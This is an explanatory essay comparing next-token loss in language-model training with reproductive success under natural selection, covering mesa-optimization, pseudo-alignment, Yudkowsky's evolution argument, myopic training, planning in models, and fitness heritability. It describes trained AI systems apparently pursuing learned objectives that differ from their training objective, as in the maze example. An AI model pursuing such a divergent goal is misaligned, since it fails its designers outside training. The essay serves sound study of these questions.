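# How directly an objective depends on behavior: next-token loss compared with reproductive success

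## Two selection processes and the goals of what they produce

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Engineers train one by repeatedly scoring a network's predictions against real text and adjusting the network to improve the score. Natural selection also shapes complicated systems through something like a score, the number of offspring they leave. People who worry about what advanced AI systems will pursue have long used natural selection to forecast the results of training. Selection for reproduction produced humans, but most humans do not try to leave as many descendants as possible. By analogy, a network trained to predict text might end up with goals that have little to do with prediction.

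The analogy between training and natural selection has a weakness. A language model's loss is computed from its output in a short calculation, while an animal's reproductive success depends on its behavior less directly, because weather, rivals, mates and accidents also affect it over years. Whether that difference matters depends partly on what human evolution showed.

### What training and natural selection adjust

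Tokens are pieces of text, mostly words or parts of words. Given "the capital of France is", a good network might assign "Paris" a probability of 90% and divide the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. To write text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. The network computes its output from the input using arithmetic with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

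Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces the idea with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. The model has one parameter, p, the probability of heads. A fair coin would give this result about 0.1 percent of the time. As p rises, the result becomes more probable, peaking at about 24 percent when p = 0.85, the value that best fits the tosses. A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, and its data is a large body of text instead of coin tosses. Its loss falls as it gives more probability to the token that actually came next.

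Nobody can find the best values for billions of parameters by plotting a curve, so gradient descent, the standard method, uses local information. Boston University's course notes *NN I* compare it to being lost in the mountains in fog, where you find the direction of steepest descent, take a few steps that way, and look around again. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how this works in a language model. For each batch of tokens, the algorithm calculates how much better or worse the predictions would have been if each parameter had been slightly different. It then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the predictions. At no point does anyone specify what the network should pursue, or whether it should pursue anything.

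Natural selection acts on populations in which individuals differ and pass some of their differences to their offspring. Types that leave more offspring become more common. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the rule as a multiplication: a type's share of the next generation equals its present share times its relative fitness, where the average relative fitness across the population is one. Suppose two types each make up half of a population and have relative fitness 1.1 and 0.9. After one generation, their shares are 55 and 45 percent. If the ratio of their fitnesses stays the same, the shares are about 60 and 40 percent a generation later.

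*Reproductive success* is the number of offspring an individual leaves. *Inclusive fitness* also counts the individual's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. For example, helping a full sister (relatedness one half) raise two children she would otherwise have lost adds as much to a person's inclusive fitness as having one child of their own. Writers on AI usually have inclusive fitness in mind and call it inclusive genetic fitness.

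Frank's larger aim is to show that selection and gradient descent share a mathematical form. In both, the change in a set of parameters (for organisms, average traits) equals the slope of performance with respect to those parameters, multiplied by a matrix that rescales the step, plus terms for bias and noise. For natural selection, the matrix records how traits vary together in the population, so selection by itself cannot change a trait that does not vary. Frank presents the equation as a way of partitioning change and states that it is not an empirical hypothesis. The equation gives some reason to group the two processes together, but no reason to carry conclusions about goals from one to the other, because it takes the slope of performance as given and has no term for what lies between a behavior and its performance.

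The two processes also adjust different things. Selection changes a genome of about 3 billion DNA bases, or some 750 megabytes, which then has to grow an entire brain, while gradient descent changes every parameter of the network directly. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* emphasizes this bottleneck and concludes that gradient descent would yield different results from evolution even in the same environment. So Yudkowsky and Soares, who rely heavily on the analogy, do not expect it to hold in detail.

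### The objective that selects and the objective a system pursues

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this discussion. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the parameters. The paper calls it the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*, which for a language model in its main phase of training is to minimize the next-token loss. The trained network might also run a search of its own. If it does, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below"), and the criterion inside its search is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the base objective, whereas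 the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that performed well.

A system can score very well without having a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a person designed it to, not because it searches for ways to do so. Most organisms are more like the bottle cap than the designer. A plant, for example, carries out heuristics that selection put in place. Hubinger and colleagues also define a *behavioral objective* as the objective that an ideal observer would infer from a system's behavior. Even a bottle cap has a trivial behavioral objective, so good behavior alone cannot show whether a system is searching internally.

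For systems that do search, they summarize the relation between the two objectives in a pair of equations:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters and π_θ for the behavior they produce. The equation on the right assumes that the system finds the behavior that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. The equation on the left selects parameters by how well that behavior scores on O_base. The inner objective affects selection only through behavior, so two systems that behave alike throughout training receive the same score, even if their inner objectives differ.

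Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to walk to the door of a maze, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward on every training maze. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent may walk competently to a red object instead of the door. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective on past data but differs from it elsewhere. The mismatch matters in practice because it can cause failures in new circumstances, even though it does no harm and can't be seen in the agent's behavior while circumstances stay as they were in training.

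"Risks from Learned Optimization" also applies the terms "base objective" and "mesa-optimizer" to evolution. To a first approximation, the base objective is inclusive fitness, human brains are mesa-optimizers, and people who decide not to have children pursue their own objectives at the expense of inclusive fitness. A footnote cautions that the real situation is more complicated and that the analogy is not expected to survive close scrutiny. It presents the analogy as an evocative illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof.

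Much confusion in this area comes from conflating two relations a system can have to an objective. A system *represents* a quantity if its internal state carries usable information about it. It *pursues* the quantity if it chooses outputs because they improve that quantity. An evolutionary biologist represents inclusive fitness better than anyone did before Darwin, but may have no children and not regret it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with an offer that a person could understand perfectly and still find abhorrent: someone kills you now and uses your atoms to build an entity that maximizes the inclusive fitness of your genes.

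Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction between *internalization* and *modeling* of the base objective. A system internalizes the base objective when training adjusts the system's own objective until the two agree. A system that models the base objective has learned what it is, as a fact about its situation, but may still have a different objective of its own.

The same goes for text prediction. A *direct predictor* turns context into probabilities without using a goal, while a *loss-pursuing predictor* selects probabilities because it predicts they will give low loss. The two may output identical probabilities on the training text. A direct predictor may also represent something about its loss, such as how uncertain the next token is, without treating that quantity as a target.

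### Yudkowsky's claim

The best-known use of evolution as a warning is item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of obstacles to safe AI that Yudkowsky wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He claims that training hard on an exact loss function does not by itself create an explicit internal representation of that loss which the system keeps pursuing when its environment changes. His example is human evolution, in which selection applied a simple, exact criterion for a very long time, yet humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness. He calls this the only case we know about, but he also sees deep theoretical reasons to expect that the first solutions a limited search finds will do well on the criterion used to select them without having that criterion as their goal.

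In Yudkowsky's account, the divergence came late. Humans still served selection's criterion after farming began, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and the break came with a fast burst of technology that included contraception. He also anticipates the objection that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than evolution. He answers that people who raise it rely on data that don't include an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence.

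The modest version of the claim is that training on a loss does not guarantee a system that pursues that loss. One counterexample is enough to establish this, and humans are one. A more ambitious version is that we should expect trained systems not to pursue their loss. A single case, produced by a different kind of optimizer, is weak evidence for that, so this version has to rest mainly on the theoretical reasons. *The evolution argument sucks*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the modest version and rejects anything stronger. One of its objections is that evolution produces a general design, from which each individual still has to develop, while a training run produces one particular working system.

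Critics still respond to the analogy between evolution and AI training, which suggests that it remains influential. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, it is central to a chapter of that 2025 book called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares gave a version on the podcast Clearer Thinking: a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but people later invented Oreos.

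Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses the analogy with evolution to dispute the view that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor and so cannot really think. The post argues that everything about humans stems from what helped reproduction, yet a person who works on a math problem is thinking about math. Similarly, a network trained on next-token prediction need not contain anything like deliberation about the next token. The post then concedes that the comparison is slightly off. Evolution built brains that learn during a lifetime, largely by predicting what the senses will register next, and this learning is a closer match for next-token training. Evolution itself corresponds better to the companies that design the models. If that is right, reproductive fitness may be the wrong thing to compare with next-token loss.

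### The closeness argument

Hubinger and colleagues noticed one respect in which the human case may be special. Nothing that reached the senses of early humans allowed them to infer that DNA exists, or how their actions bore on their genetic fitness. To pursue fitness they would have needed an inborn model of the whole business. A model of food or pain can be much shorter, because food and pain relate directly to what the senses report. From this observation it is a short way to a reply to Yudkowsky, the closeness argument:

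1. A language model's loss lies much nearer to its output than reproductive success lies to an animal's behavior.
2. The nearer an objective lies to what a system does, the easier it is for the system to represent.
3. The easier an objective is to represent, the likelier the system is to pursue it.

All else equal, these differences together make a network more likely to pursue its loss than humans were to pursue fitness, and they make the human case a poor guide to networks. They do not make the network safe. Yudkowsky holds that current methods, to the extent that they work at all, can only aim a system at direct functions of its sense data and reward, and he thinks a powerful system that maximized such a function would be lethal.

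Each of the three claims could be false while the other two are true. "Nearer" refers to causal distance, meaning how much lies between a behavior and the score it receives. This distance depends on the number of intermediate steps, the delay, the noise, and how far the system can observe or influence the path. A score can be near by one of these measures and remote by another. For example, it might follow from an output in a single step of arithmetic that the system never observes. How near the objective is may also change during a model's training, since developers usually follow next-token loss with training on other scores, such as human ratings of whole answers, where a person's judgment comes between the output and the score.

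Even if the loss depends very directly on a model's output, it might still be hard for the model to represent, or representing it might not be useful. What a network can encode depends on what its input contains, and what it does encode depends on what helps it predict. A language model may well represent inclusive fitness, which does not depend directly on the model's output, because biology textbooks explain it at length, but no textbook contains the model's own loss on the sentence it is processing.

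An accessible objective does not have to become a goal. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, which is enough to explain why they did not pursue it. Many people today have the concept, but few have made fitness their aim. Similarly, having a concept of the training objective removes an obstacle to a network pursuing it, but training may or may not then push the network toward it.

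## How a network's output determines its next-token loss

The closeness argument starts from how directly a language model's loss depends on its output. For a single prediction, a few lines of arithmetic turn the output into the loss, and the training program can calculate exactly how any change in the output would change the loss.

### From logits to loss

At each position in a text, the last layer of a network produces a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, the *logits*, can be any positive or negative numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

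p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its probability. The *cross-entropy loss* at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to y, the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p_y = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_y

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. In examples from the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a probability of 0.5 on the correct token gives a loss of about 0.693 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.605. Training averages these losses over many positions.

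If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the second token comes next, the loss is −log 0.245, or 1.41 nats.

To reduce the loss, gradient descent needs to know how it would respond to a small change in each logit. The second form of the loss makes this easy to work out. The derivative of log Σ_k exp(z_k) with respect to z_i is p_i, and the term −z_y contributes −1 for the token that came and nothing for the others. The gradient is therefore the list of probabilities minus a "one-hot" list, which has a 1 for the actual token and 0 everywhere else. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a 2021 textbook, describes it as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what happened. For the three-token example it works out as follows:

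| Token that comes next | Loss (nats) | Gradient on the three logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.41 | −0.335, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Second | 1.41 | 0.665, −0.755, 0.090 |
| Third | 2.41 | 0.665, 0.245, −0.910 |

All three logits get a nonzero gradient because the probabilities have to add up to one. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) derives the general rule that raising one token's logit takes probability from every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. In the example, raising the second logit increases the second token's probability at a rate of 0.185, of which 0.163 comes from the first token and 0.022 from the third.

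Gradient descent moves against the gradient. If it could subtract the middle row of the table from the logits directly, they would become 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090. The second token's probability would rise from 0.245 to 0.551, and its loss would fall to 0.60. But training can only change logits by changing parameters, which the network also uses for all its other predictions. Training computes the gradient for those parameters by applying the chain rule backward through each layer, a procedure called backpropagation.

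*Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (2018) points out that training uses only the gradient of the loss, not its value. Adding 100 to every loss would therefore produce the same trained network. The training program computes the loss, and the network does not receive it as an input.

### Training on fixed text

Given "the capital of France is", a network that strongly favors "Paris" might assign a probability of 0.1 percent to "beautiful". If the training text continues with "beautiful", the network's loss on that token is 6.9 nats, and its next input is "the capital of France is beautiful", regardless of what it predicted. Using the training text as input in this way is called *teacher forcing*, which *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) credits to Williams and Zipser (1989).

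Because the whole text exists in advance, the network can make all its predictions in a single pass. A chunk of five tokens supplies four inputs and four targets, where each target is the token after its input, and a mask prevents each position from reading later ones. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) notes that predicting each token from the actual tokens before it follows from maximizing the probability of the text, because a text's probability is the product of each token's probability given those preceding tokens.

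The parameters and the preceding text determine the logits, which determine the probabilities. These probabilities and the actual next token then determine the loss, without any intervening events in the outside world. The output cannot influence that token, which a person usually wrote long before training began.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) calls training on fixed text consequence-blind. The network's predictions don't change the text that follows, so training doesn't push the network to make that text easier to predict, for instance by producing something repetitive. This no longer holds if the training data include text that the model or a similar one produced. It also doesn't hold when developers use reinforcement learning on a model's own writing, because each token the model picks then becomes part of its later input.

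When a trained model writes text, its outputs also become its inputs. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe the standard worry that errors will accumulate. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86 percent. Next-token training does not penalize this accumulation, because the network reads fixed text during training instead of its own outputs.

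Bachmann and Nagarajan are more concerned about what teacher forcing fails to teach. They built a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point, and the network has to list the points on the one path that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because it requires looking ahead to find which path reaches the goal. During training, the network is given the correct first step before it predicts the second, and from then on it can look up which point follows the last one. It learns this shortcut for the later steps, which then don't help it learn the first. Two kinds of network failed the task even on new puzzles of the type they had trained on. In some settings, training them to predict several tokens at once, without giving them the partial answer, fixed the problem. The puzzle is artificial, but it shows that a loss can depend directly on a network's output and still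 fail to teach the computation that a task requires.

### An exact gradient from random data

For a given context and next token, the gradient is exact, apart from rounding. But that token is only one of those that could have followed the context, and the network has to learn about the source of the text from such samples.

Suppose that in the three-token example the source continues with the three tokens 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent of the time. The network's probabilities then match the source's exactly, and no change to them would lower the average loss. Every row of the table still shows a nonzero gradient, because the rows cancel only when weighted by how often each token comes next. In general, the average gradient on the logits equals the network's probabilities minus the source's, but the training data doesn't include the source's probabilities. Most long passages occur only once in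 a training set, with a single continuation, so the network has to learn the rest of the distribution from similar passages.

Developers reduce the noise by averaging over large batches. For *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), Monea, Godey and colleagues trained research models on 96 sequences of 4,096 tokens per update, or about 400,000 tokens. If the tokens were independent, the random error would be about 630 times smaller than with one token. The real reduction is smaller because neighboring tokens in a document are related.

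This noise comes from variation in which token appears next. Once the token is known, the training program can calculate the loss that any other set of probabilities would have received, so the noise does not obscure how the output affected the loss.

### Expected loss and realized loss

The network has much less information than the training program. When it makes a prediction it does not have the next token, so it cannot compute its *realized loss*, which in the example could be 0.41, 1.41 or 2.41 nats. It could compute its *expected loss*, the average of these weighted by its own probabilities:

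0.665 × 0.41 + 0.245 × 1.41 + 0.090 × 2.41 = 0.83 nats

A network's expected loss under its own predicted probabilities is the entropy of those probabilities, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The logits that determine this entropy appear only at the end of the network's computation, so to use its expected loss while working on a prediction, the network would have to estimate it in an earlier layer.

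The network receives the actual token as input at the next position. It could then roughly estimate the probability it had assigned to that token, if its states at the earlier position carried enough information about the prediction. Later positions can use those states, but not the final probabilities. The estimate can't change the earlier loss, but it might help with later predictions, for example if a run of unlikely words suggests that the text is in an unfamiliar dialect.

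A low expected loss does not guarantee a low realized loss. If the logits in the example were 20, 10 and 0, the expected loss would be about 0.0005 nats, but the realized loss would be 10 nats if the second token came next. A network that reduced its expected loss simply by reporting more confident probabilities would do badly on real text.

How closely a model's expected loss, or entropy, matches its actual loss on average depends on the model and the text. The two match on text sampled from the model's own probabilities, because those probabilities generate the tokens, so comparisons with human text are more informative. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of models' generated text with the same models' loss on human text, for four families of models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The loss on human text stayed level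 or fell slightly as the text went on. Entropy on generated text rose with length, which Cao and colleagues attribute to models taking in their own slightly wrong outputs. On the two prose datasets, this drift was about as large in large models as in small ones. Training models to follow instructions lowered their entropy but raised their loss on human text, leaving the largest with too little entropy to match that loss. After such training, a model's expected loss may understate how badly it would predict ordinary text.

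### How later losses train earlier states

The logits at one position affect only the loss at that position. The internal states that produce them have a wider influence. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a mechanism called attention lets each position read the internal states of earlier ones. A state at position 5 therefore affects the loss at position 5 and also the losses at positions 6, 7 and beyond. Backpropagation follows all of these routes. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the full gradient as a double sum:

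∇L = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

Here ℓ_j is the loss at position j, and θ_i is the parameters as used at position i. The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i, while the terms with j > i train the states at position i to be useful at later positions. These routes are longer than the one from logits to loss, but they stay inside the network's computation, so backpropagation assigns credit exactly.

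In a comment on janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld separates the two effects with a toy model. One component encodes an input, a second uses the encoding to predict a first target, and a third uses the encoding and the true first target to predict a second one. Training adjusts the encoder for both predictions, so with limited capacity it may reduce accuracy on the first to gain more on the second. Training adjusts the second component only for the first prediction, because nothing later uses its output. Similarly, next-token training can shape a network's states to prepare for later tokens without favoring outputs that influence those tokens.

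*How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower". Language models start to retrieve facts such as its location as soon as they read the name, although the next word is probably "is". Wu and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it does not help with the current one. In *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps with the current token also happens to be useful later.

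Wu and colleagues used *myopic training*, which removes the terms with j > i, to tell them apart. Later positions can still read earlier states, but their losses no longer train those states. If pre-caching matters, a myopic network should do worse. They first tried an artificial task in which the right answer sometimes depends on a difficult function of the previous ten inputs, so computing the function early helps. Ordinary networks had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the function was needed. Myopic networks had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than the 1.26 from always guessing zero.

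The difference was much smaller in natural language. A 124-million-parameter network of the GPT-2 design reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. So most of the benefit of context survived without any training to prepare for the future, which favors the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Among the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. That result is harder to interpret, because these models started from checkpoints from ordinary training, and a larger model may have had more pre-caching to lose. Informal experiments in janus's post showed the same trend in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but without published numbers.

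Later evidence is mixed. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny transformers on simple children's stories and found a far larger gap than Wu and colleagues did, with losses of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. Unlike Wu and colleagues' version, their myopic training also stops later losses from training the parameters that prepare earlier states for attention to read, which may explain part of the difference. They also point out a third source of seemingly useless features. A network uses the same parameters at every position, so something it learns because it helps at one position will also appear at positions where it does not. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, the features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less than others to guessing upcoming tokens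 from the current state, which Rofin and colleagues take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

If preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the current one, separating the two tasks should lower the loss. Monea and colleagues added a step after each token to make the prediction, leaving the original step to store information for later tokens. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this reduced the loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A control network with the extra step but no separation reached 2.410, so most of the improvement came with the extra computation and about 0.02 came with the separation.

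Rhyming verse shows preparation more directly. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes before it wrote the next line. Researchers disagree about how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and in two families of models found it clearly only in the largest member. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the internal representation of the rhyme in Qwen-3 models. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme, but the words they wrote before it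 did not make it any more likely.

Next-token training can lead a network to choose words that build up to a rhyme, even though this looks like steering text toward an easy continuation, which the training does not encourage. Human poets choose the middle of a line with its ending in mind, so a network that guesses the ending can predict the middle better. When the network later writes its own verse, it may build up to its rhymes because the poets did.

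## How behavior affects reproductive success

The training program calculates a language model's loss from its output in a few lines of arithmetic, and it could do the same for any other output. An animal's behavior affects its reproductive success through months or years of other events, and nobody can rerun the animal's life to see how many offspring it would have had if it had behaved differently.

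### From a gene to a grandchild

Mountain chickadees are small songbirds that live all year in the mountains of western North America. Each bird hides tens of thousands of food items in autumn and early winter and has to find them again when food is scarce. According to *Small scale, elevation- and environmental-related differences in life history strategies*, the spatial memory they use to find this food has a strong genetic basis, is under natural selection, and predicts how long a bird lives, particularly at high elevations. Inherited differences in memory should therefore lead to differences in reproduction, but indirectly, through many intermediate steps.

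Selection requires inherited variation, and food-storing species may differ in how much they have. A genome-wide study found that chickadees' performance on a memory task varied with their genes. *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird* suggests that genes matter less to spatial memory in the toutouwai of New Zealand than in chickadees. One possible reason is that toutouwai can catch large invertebrates even in the coldest part of the year, so a bird that forgets where it hid food loses less.

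Genes and experience both affect memory by affecting how the brain grows. *Adding the neuro to cognition* describes evidence that the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, grew in food-storing birds as they gained experience of storing. Parental care may also help, since larger nestlings may develop better memories. No gene can encode where a bird will put a particular seed, so the bird has to learn each location.

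*Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* describes experiments in which chickadees stored and retrieved food in an arena with many concealed sites. The birds used memory, but each also had stable preferences for certain areas and was influenced by how near a site was. Neither habit requires a bird to remember what a site contains, so a bird with a poor memory may still find its seeds. Even if a bird remembers exactly where its seeds are, another animal may eat them first.

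A recovered seed helps a bird survive the winter only if the bird would otherwise have starved and nothing else kills it. A surviving bird still needs a mate to reproduce. *What's in a mate?* reports that when breeding conditions are good, female chickadees lay more eggs if their mate has better spatial memory. It is unclear whether females watch males retrieve food or judge them indirectly. In other species, competition for breeding places affects reproductive success. *The contribution of extra‐pair paternity* analyzed 123 male Seychelles warblers that gained a breeding position and fathered at least one chick. Males had more offspring if they lived longer, gained the position earlier, or fathered a larger share of their young outside their own group.

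The number of offspring also depends on conditions the parent can't control. For Eleonora's falcons, the statistical model in *Reproductive senescence in a polymorphic raptor* predicts one fledgling for a bird with an observed lifespan of two years, three for five years and seven for nine years. Among the longer-lived birds, those that had favorable winds early in life were expected to produce about nine fledglings, compared with six for those with unfavorable winds.

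Finally, the young must themselves survive and breed. Each chick inherits only half of a parent's genes, so it may not carry the variants that helped that parent find food. By the time the young have chicks of their own, several years have passed since their parent found the seed.

These studies cover separate links, some of them in different species, so they can't be combined into one figure for the strength of the whole chain. To estimate that, biologists need lifetime offspring counts for many related individuals.

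### Inherited differences and luck

The largest such effort is by Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*. They combined field studies of 19 wild populations of birds and mammals, covering 15 species and 249,430 individuals. The studies had run for 11 to 63 years. They measured fitness as the number of offspring an animal produced in its life, which was zero for the many that died young. Bonnet and colleagues used records of who was related to whom to estimate how much relatives resembled each other in this number for genetic reasons, after allowing for influences such as a shared mother or year of birth.

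*Heritability* here means the share of the variation among individuals that comes from additive genetic differences, the kind that parents reliably pass on to offspring. The heritability of lifetime reproduction averaged 2.99 percent (95 percent credible interval 0.80 to 6.60 percent) and was below 1 percent in 11 of the 19 populations. Heritability is the square of the correlation between an individual's additive genetic value and its outcome, so 3 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17. Knowing an animal's additive genetic value exactly would therefore help little in predicting how many offspring it will have.

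Low heritability does not mean that selection was weak. Bonnet and colleagues calculated the additive genetic variance in relative fitness, which is an animal's number of offspring divided by the population average. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that this variance equals the proportional increase in average fitness that selection would cause in one generation if nothing else changed. The median was 0.10, or 10 percent per generation, and the mean was 0.185, about double earlier estimates. Heritability was low because the total variation was so large. A population with the mean additive genetic variance of 0.185 and the mean heritability of 0.0299 would have a total variance of 0.185 / 0.0299, or about 6.2, around an average fitness of 1.

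None of the populations grew exponentially, as they would have if selection had acted alone, so other processes such as mutation, immigration or a worsening environment must have offset its effect. The evidence for genetic variance in fitness was clear in only about half of them. Estimates from single populations vary as widely. *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated* reports a heritability of 25 percent for lifetime breeding success in wild female baboons in Kenya, all of it due to differences in survival to a first successful birth. But the estimate implied faster evolution than the researchers observed, and social effects may have inflated it. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, used 28 years of data on about 6,000 common terns and estimated a genetic variance of effectively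 zero, with high uncertainty. McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues (2014), in *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness*, found a similar result in North American red squirrels.

If inherited differences explain so little, chance may explain much of the rest. The ecologists Snyder and Ellner (2018), in *Pluck or luck*, separate the two with a standard formula:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | x)] + Var(E[R | x])

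Here R is an individual's lifetime number of offspring and x is a trait that stays fixed for life. Var(E[R | x]) measures how much the expected number of offspring differs between individuals with different traits. E[Var(R | x)], which Snyder and Ellner call luck, is the average variance in number of offspring among individuals with the same trait.

Chance can produce very unequal lives among identical animals. In Snyder and Ellner's model of black-legged kittiwakes, an adult of average quality has an 81 percent chance of surviving each year. Of these birds, 53 percent would live at least three more years and 12 percent at least ten. The longer-lived birds would breed more often.

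Snyder and Ellner also modeled a shrub and a grass in Idaho. Most of the variation in lifetime reproduction came from what happened to the plants after age two, especially how long they lived. Crowding in the first year and size at age two each accounted for less than 2 percent, even though seedlings close to a large plant of their own species usually die. Snyder and Ellner had expected a seedling's surroundings to be decisive.

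Snyder and Ellner (2024) later divided luck into several kinds in *To Prosper, Live Long*. The table gives each source's share of the variance in lifetime reproduction in their models of two seabirds and a small fish.

| Source of variation | Southern fulmar | Black-legged kittiwake | Woolly sculpin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed traits | 19.6% | 22.3% | Not modeled |
| Luck in survival | 55.7% | 58.2% | 24.3% |
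| Luck in growth or change of life stage | 23.9% | 19.0% | 1.4% |
| Changes in the environment | 0.7% | Not modeled | 62.6% |
| Luck in number of young per breeding attempt | 0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Environment at birth | Not modeled | Not modeled | 3.4% |

A long life matters most for the seabirds' reproductive success because they raise at most a few chicks a year. Sculpins can produce more than 20 young in a good year and almost none in a bad one, so being alive in a good year matters more for them than living long.

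These percentages depend on the model. The 2018 kittiwake model attributed 38.9 percent of the variance to fixed traits, compared with 22.3 percent in the other. "Luck" is the variance that the traits in the model don't explain, so an important trait that nobody measured would count as luck. However, both kittiwake models assume that the birds most likely to survive are also the most likely to breed, which maximizes the contribution of traits.

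Even a real association between a trait and reproduction can be misleading. *Bigger Is Fitter?* (Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues, 2017) describes a wild rodent population in which heavier animals had higher fitness, but body mass evolved downward. An animal that copied its most successful neighbors could easily copy a trait that wasn't the cause of their success.

### Detecting a one percent advantage

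Suppose a behavior raises an animal's average number of offspring from 2.00 to 2.02, and the variance among individuals is 2 whether or not they have the behavior. To detect the advantage, a biologist compares n animals that have it with n that don't. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(2/n + 2/n) = 2/√n

For the difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, the standard error, 2/√n, has to be 0.01, which requires 40,000 animals in each group. Even then, the observed difference would be less than two standard errors about half the time.

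Some species have a variance much higher than 2. *Lifetime reproductive output* reports an average of 1.42 offspring for the eastern hemlock (*Tsuga canadensis*), with a variance of about 1,410. The variance is this high because most trees die small, while a few grow large and reproduce for a long time. Detecting a one percent advantage in the hemlock by the same method would take about 56 million trees per group.

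Natural selection can still act on an advantage this small, because the advantage does not have to be detected to accumulate over generations. If chance plays no part, a type that leaves 1 percent more offspring than another in every generation grows from 1 percent of the population to half in about 460 generations. Chance does affect real populations, but Snyder and Ellner show that its effect on the average trait is smaller in larger populations, since good and bad luck average out across individuals with similar traits.

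An individual animal lives only once, so it can't try a behavior in 40,000 lives and average the results. Luck therefore hinders an animal from learning which behaviors increase its fitness much more than it hinders selection from favoring those behaviors. Next-token training is noisy too, because each batch is only a sample of text, but that noise doesn't hide how an output affected its loss.

### Whether fitness was a fixed target

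Writers on AI usually use "fitness" to mean inclusive fitness, which counting offspring measures only roughly. Inclusive fitness can't be measured during an organism's lifetime, only estimated later from how many descendants it and its relatives have. When a woman dies at 80 with three grandchildren, for example, the number of her great-grandchildren is still unknown. Inclusive fitness also depends on what would have happened if the organism had acted differently. If the woman helped her sister raise two children, it matters whether they would have survived without her, which can't be determined by counting living relatives.

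Inclusive fitness would be nearly useless as a reward for learning within a lifetime, because the signal would come rarely, long after the behavior that caused it, and often after the learner's death. Food and sex give much earlier signals, which is one reason to expect selection to make animals want them directly. Next-token loss gives a signal for every predicted token in training, without a long delay.

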